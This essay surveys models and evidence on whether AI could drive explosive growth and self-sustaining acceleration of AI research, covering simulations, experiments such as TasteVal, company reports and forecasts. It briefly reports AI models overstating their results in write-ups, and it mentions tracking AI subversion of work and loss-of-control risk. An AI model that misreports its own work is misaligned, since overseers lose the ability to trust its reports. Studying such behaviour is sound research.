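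Part of the rise in growth does not come from AI. To match historical data, the model includes an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percentage points a year, which Jones and Tonetti assume slowly fades. This drag is larger than the whole rise in growth from 2% to 2.5%. The March draft's figures for growth and income are also not quite consistent, since income can be 13% above trend in 2060 only if growth reaches 2.5% well before 2075.

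Jones and Tonetti ran each scenario in three versions. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people keep 3% of the tasks forever. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI follows past patterns, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years, even though one ends in explosive growth and another in growth of about 0.5% a year.

In the computer scenario, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people throughout the economy. Growth in income per person starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. With x at 1.06 and g₀ at 4.2%, the single-equation formula from the theory of explosions, 1/(x·g₀), would put the explosion only 23 years after the start. In the full simulation, the explosion takes almost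 40 years because the remaining human tasks limit output until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

The scenario also starts with growth at more than twice the usual US rate. An economy that began at 2% would take longer to reach the same point, so "around 2060" applies to an economy that already resembled the computer industry in 2020. Growth is somewhat faster in the revised simulations, where it reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor.

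### The last human tasks

The main objection to the paper is that its results depend on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks, and that the past is a poor guide to this. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He accepts the model's structure and argues that the same equations would produce this forecast if automation were faster.

Bayesian Investor argues that earlier machines had to be designed for one task at a time, which left a long tail of tasks to humans. AI systems can now transfer what they learn from one task to another. This change barely shows in data that end between 2017 and 2023, but it does show in AI benchmarks, such as the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. On this view, robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and after that growth will be limited by things like energy.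 The value of σ between human and machine tasks would then no longer matter.

The weakest step is from cognitive to physical work. Bayesian Investor assumes that the trend on cognitive benchmarks also holds for robots, and treats the remaining hardware problems as ordinary engineering. Even if that is right, companies would still have to build and deploy enormous numbers of robots.

Jones and Tonetti partly answer the objection in their paper. They treat their two scenarios as extremes, expect reality to be a mixture, and find that the flywheel eventually dominates unless some tasks always need people. But they expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. In the talk, Charles Jones cites self-driving cars as a precedent, because more than 20 years have passed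 since a driverless car won the desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. In the abstract of the essay behind the talk, he adds that people still decide which hypotheses to test, however fast computers calculate.

The self-driving example is good evidence that going from a demonstration to widespread use can take decades. It is weaker evidence about machines that learn many tasks at once, because engineers developed self-driving cars only for driving.

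Charles Jones has since worked with much faster automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial one, GDP is 8% higher by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June, according to the author's note in 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay. The scenarios are not forecasts, but they show how much an economist who stresses weak links can change the result by changing the speed of automation.

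In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect an explosion in what AI can do, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, because new capabilities affect GDP with long and variable delays.

### Simulations with faster results

Other simulations derive the speed of automation from computing power, an approach that goes back to Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Davidson assumed that AI can do a given task once developers train a model with enough effective compute, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More investment, better chips and better algorithms therefore let AI do more tasks, and AI that does some of the research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms.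 Tasks are complements in this model too. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI built on this approach in 2025 with GATE, an interactive model of the whole economy. It keeps the link between computing and automation but adds investors who foresee the returns from automation and so spend heavily on chips today, although rapid expansion costs them extra. With the standard settings, growth reaches double digits well before AI can do every task.

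Investment also matters in other models. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output, so in their model the prospect of faster growth cannot bring forward the investment that would cause it.

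*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates only research on AI software. It begins when AI has just taken over all of that research, so no human tasks remain. The stock of computers is fixed, and r starts at around 1.2, in the middle of their range, and falls as software approaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, measured at the recent pace, in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. The simulation does not include GDP, so its results are compatible with slow growth in the wider economy.

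| Simulation | σ between tasks | Path of automation | Starting growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year, rising slowly | Income per person: 2% a year | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, economy like computers | 0.3 | About 4% of remaining human tasks a year, rising | Income per person: 4.2% a year | Infinite income around 2060 unless some tasks stay human |
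| Davidson (2023) | Below 1 | Follows effective compute | Recent world growth | From 20% to all cognitive tasks in about 3 years |
| GATE | Below 1 | Follows effective compute and planned investment | Recent world growth | Double-digit growth before full automation |
| Davidson and Halperin | 1 | Fixed: all software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | Software efficiency triples yearly, chips improve 37% | Singularity in about 6 years |
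| Davidson and Houlden | No human tasks in software research | Complete at the start | Recent pace of AI progress | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress in under a year |

Davidson and Halperin's simulation differs from the others mainly in σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 1, automating a fixed 5% of tasks outside software is enough for the feedback loop to produce explosive growth. This would be impossible with the weak links of Jones and Tonetti, where σ is below 1 and the tasks not yet automated limit output.

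Results differ across models of the wider economy with σ below 1 mostly because the speed of automation differs. A rough measure of that speed is q/(1 − σ), the yearly growth in effective labour when machines are plentiful.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US history) | 2.4% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 5.7% | 8% | 12% |
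| 20% | 29% | 40% | 60% |

Raising σ from the lowest value in the table to the highest roughly doubles growth. Speeding up automation from its historical rate to 20% a year, which would halve the tasks left to humans every three and a half years, multiplies growth by 12. Growth can therefore be very fast even when tasks are strong complements, as long as automation continues at that speed and companies can build enough machines. Once automation stops, σ determines how much growth remains.

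Simulations that keep people in research give more cautious results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, a 2024 discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, Derick Almeida, Wim Naudé and Tiago Sequeira added AI to the idea production function in three ways, including as a tool that makes researchers more productive, and calibrated the results to US data. Growth exploded only with very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters, and they concluded that an explosion is not imminent. This agrees with the theory of partial automation, in which a single improvement in researchers' tools has only a level effect.

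The two sides base their speeds of automation on different kinds of evidence, and both kinds are weak. Jones and Tonetti use a language model's estimates of what machines did in past decades. The compute-based models use guesses about how much computation each task requires, including tasks that no AI system can do yet. Directly observing how quickly AI takes over the tasks of one occupation would provide better evidence, and AI companies can do this with their own researchers.

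## Experiments and reports on AI doing AI research

Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much more research gets done each time AI systems become more capable. Researchers cannot estimate this from historical data, because until recently people did nearly all the work. The evidence comes from experiments that give AI systems and people the same problems, and from AI companies' reports about their own staff.

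### Choosing which experiments to run

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

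Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same AI programmer under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem and scored the model by how much computing it needed. A model that took 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 would have a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among the best models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

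The quality of the final results rose much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because extra computing improves results less and less within a single problem. If they describe the same progress, doubling the computing has recently improved the result by only about 15%, so a slightly better result counts as a large saving in computing. The saving is the right measure for a growth model, since it works like extra computing for experiments. But part of its recent acceleration may come from results levelling off near the experts' standard.

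The problems were also unusually well defined, because the models could check their progress against a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by half or more. The drop is not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts always had the score.

If computing is the bottleneck, it matters whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence on this. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it used computing 1.38 times as efficiently, though the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Total costs rose by 53%.

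### Inventing something new

Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to sort 540 of the final answers by novelty. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known components. None contained a component missing from the literature, and neither did the human experts' answers. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to improve the results, whether humans or AI do the research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a more direct test of invention, in which Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that already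 knew of the technique did better but still did not fully solve the task. The test covered only one technique, and the models might do better on one closer to existing work.

Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on, and TasteVal doesn't cover this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated agreement among people was 77%.

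AI agents also make poor use of bigger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues report METR's results from NanoGPT, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents find their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levels off after a few thousand dollars. If this is typical, 100 times as many agents would do far less than 100 times as much research.

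### What the companies report

METR ran an influential randomised trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. In a forum thread by wunan, one commenter notes that many participants were using the coding tool Cursor for the first time. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to the effect of current tools, but the trial still shows that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable.

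Most of the newer figures are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026, in which technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic has also published data on its own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of the coding agent Claude Code. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Even so, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor without people.

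Besides the 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing used for internal coding, OpenAI has reported building an automated "research intern", which it announced in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). The intern can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this figure measures how long the agents run, regardless of what they achieve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

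The agents' success still varies a lot by task. In OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Self-reports can overstate the gain even when people judge their own speed correctly, because AI changes what they do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to draw ten charts in an hour that would each have taken an hour by hand. The researcher drew charts ten times as fast, but if only two were worth drawing by hand, AI saved one hour, plus whatever the other eight are worth. Counting code can overstate the gain for the same reason. A post on the Redwood Research blog argues that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers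 would probably be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code has little value.

Making one task faster also shortens only part of a project. If programming takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still takes 70% as long as before, so the researcher works only about 1.4 times as fast.

Research also needs computing for experiments, so a large speed-up of researchers can produce a fairly small speed-up of research. Suppose that AI makes researchers four times as fast at everything, and that computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, as at OpenAI. If the amount of computing stays the same, total research effort rises about 1.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing is 1, and about 1.3-fold when it is 0.5.

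### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. They multiply three elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

(returns to research) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and use the relationship between a model's score and its training compute. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

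The second elasticity then has to be at least 1/6.5, which gives the earlier threshold of about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not yet shown a clear benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for their own work, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%.

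The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, so the feedback fades, and a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually becomes about 2.3%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How easily the answer changes

Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% is enough.

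The next table shows how fast algorithms would have to improve for the loop to sustain itself, given different speed-ups over the 16 points. In every row, research inputs triple each year.

| Speed-up of research over 16 points | Gain per point | Algorithmic progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | about 3,000-fold a year |
| 1.6 times (staff four times as fast, same computing, σ = 1) | 3% | about 350-fold a year |
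| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | about 50-fold a year |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | about 7-fold a year |
| 8 times (lines of code at Anthropic) | 14% | about 3.7-fold a year |

Tenfold progress therefore reverses the conclusion only if Anthropic's staff are about right about their speed-up and it carries over to research as a whole. It is also hard to reconcile with the index. Tenfold progress alone should add 15 points a year, but the index rose only 16 points between two Claude models released more than a year apart, even though training runs were presumably growing too. Threefold to sevenfold progress seems to fit better, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

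Also, the staff's fourfold figure describes Mythos Preview, while the 16-point increase is measured up to Opus 4.8's score. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is below 9%.

The assumed growth rate of experimental computing makes less difference. Cunningham and colleagues based it on an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If experimental computing grew only 2.5-fold a year and made up two thirds of research spending, r would be about 1.12 and the threshold about 14%.

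The computing that companies use to run AI researchers could matter more. Suppose this computing made up 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold in six months, while other inputs grew at their usual pace. Research effort would then have grown at a rate of about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If algorithms still improved only threefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 21%.

### Estimates that do not rely on asking staff

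Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on self-reports. From older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer, they infer that one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend sensibly, the percentage effect of 1% more AI researchers equals their share of research spending, so the gain per point is that share multiplied by the 15% to 30%. Even at the 30% estimate, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending for the gain to reach 15% per point.

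They found no data on that share, but OpenAI has since published some. A chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time at $119 an hour, or about $950 a day. If experiments cost twice as much as staff, agents would receive about 17% of research spending, which gives a gain of 3% to 5% per point. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than $950 a day, which would lower the agents' share. But the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, so the average is probably well above the median.

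That share may not stay low for long. At the recent growth rate, agents would account for more than half of research spending in less than three months, according to Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI would presumably slow the growth before then unless the agents were worth the money.

Jaffe and Sherburn add a channel that Cunningham and colleagues left for later work, in which better AI also chooses better experiments and so gets more from the same computing. On TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 index points, or about 15% per point, so this channel would almost reach the threshold if experiments were the only input to research. Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress in a fully automated laboratory sustains itself over most of the plausible range.

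But suppose people are still involved, and staff receive a third of research spending, experiments 60% and AI researchers the remaining 7%. Even if AI directs every experiment, the strength of the loop is then only about 0.7 with r at 1. This figure also assumes that a trend from small, tidy problems on one chip holds for research on the largest models.

### Measuring the pace of progress itself

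For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly through helping human researchers, and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

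Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling research effort, because part of the progress comes from larger training runs. On the figures above, algorithms that improve threefold a year add about 7 index points, and training compute that grows 4.5-fold adds about 10. To double the total with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to add 24 points. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it has made algorithmic progress about three times as fast. That requires at least three times the research effort if λ is 1 or less.

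That is much closer to the fourfold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported than to the 1.6-fold rise calculated for a laboratory short of computing power. AI may be doing more than saving time, for example by choosing better experiments or producing training data. But at the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives about 1.6, so METR's assessment does not rule out a computing bottleneck.

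A faster pace also doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself. Even with a loop strength of 0.56, a rapid rise in the use of AI would speed up progress for a while. Capabilities have accelerated before, when AI was doing much less of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, a change that began roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

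### Narrow and broad capabilities

METR's estimate and most of the experiments cover well-specified tasks, so they mainly measure what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The feedback loop requires only these capabilities, so research on algorithms could accelerate while AI improved only slowly at most other work.

In their model, this happens if better algorithms add less and less to broad capabilities. Suppose that once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, they improve 2.5 times as fast, but each doubling of efficiency adds only a quarter as much to broad capabilities as it did at first. Broad capabilities then improve at about 0.6 times their original pace, even though research on algorithms is accelerating.

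A similar problem can arise within AI research. If two steps in training each use half of the computing and AI can improve only one, even making that step perfectly efficient would at most double overall efficiency.

The experiments fit this picture fairly well. AI beats experts when it can check its progress against a score, and does worse when it has to invent a technique or judge which proposal is better. OpenAI's results fit less well, because agents fail at most of the complex coding for running models, even though tests should quickly show whether a program works. How easily an answer can be checked therefore doesn't fully explain which tasks are difficult for AI.

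If narrow capabilities accelerate first, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, AI might solve old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow.

### What companies could publish

AI companies already have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Other researchers have proposed tracking how staff divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives guidance on analysing how much automation accelerates progress inside a company.

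Companies have begun to publish more. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covered how researchers allocate their time and how spending on agents compares with the cost of staff. Such figures would replace the rough guess of 17% above, but would still rest on the assumption that companies spend on agents what the agents are worth.

The most direct test would be to assign older and newer models to researchers at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. If the models were only one point apart in capability, it would be hard to tell a 9% productivity gain per point from a 15% gain. Over 16 points, those gains compound to about fourfold and tenfold, and even a small trial might distinguish them. The trial would have to measure finished research, because counting tasks or lines of code would repeat the problems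 of the surveys.

### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study in which experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

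In the AI Futures Model, a simulation by the AI Futures Project, better choices of experiments can be enough to make AI progress accelerate without limit. This happened in 51% of runs with parameters that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. When Jaffe and Sherburn changed one parameter, the rate at which such choices improve, to their own estimate, it happened in 88% of runs, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend on their eight problems continues and that AI gets better at choosing research problems just as quickly.
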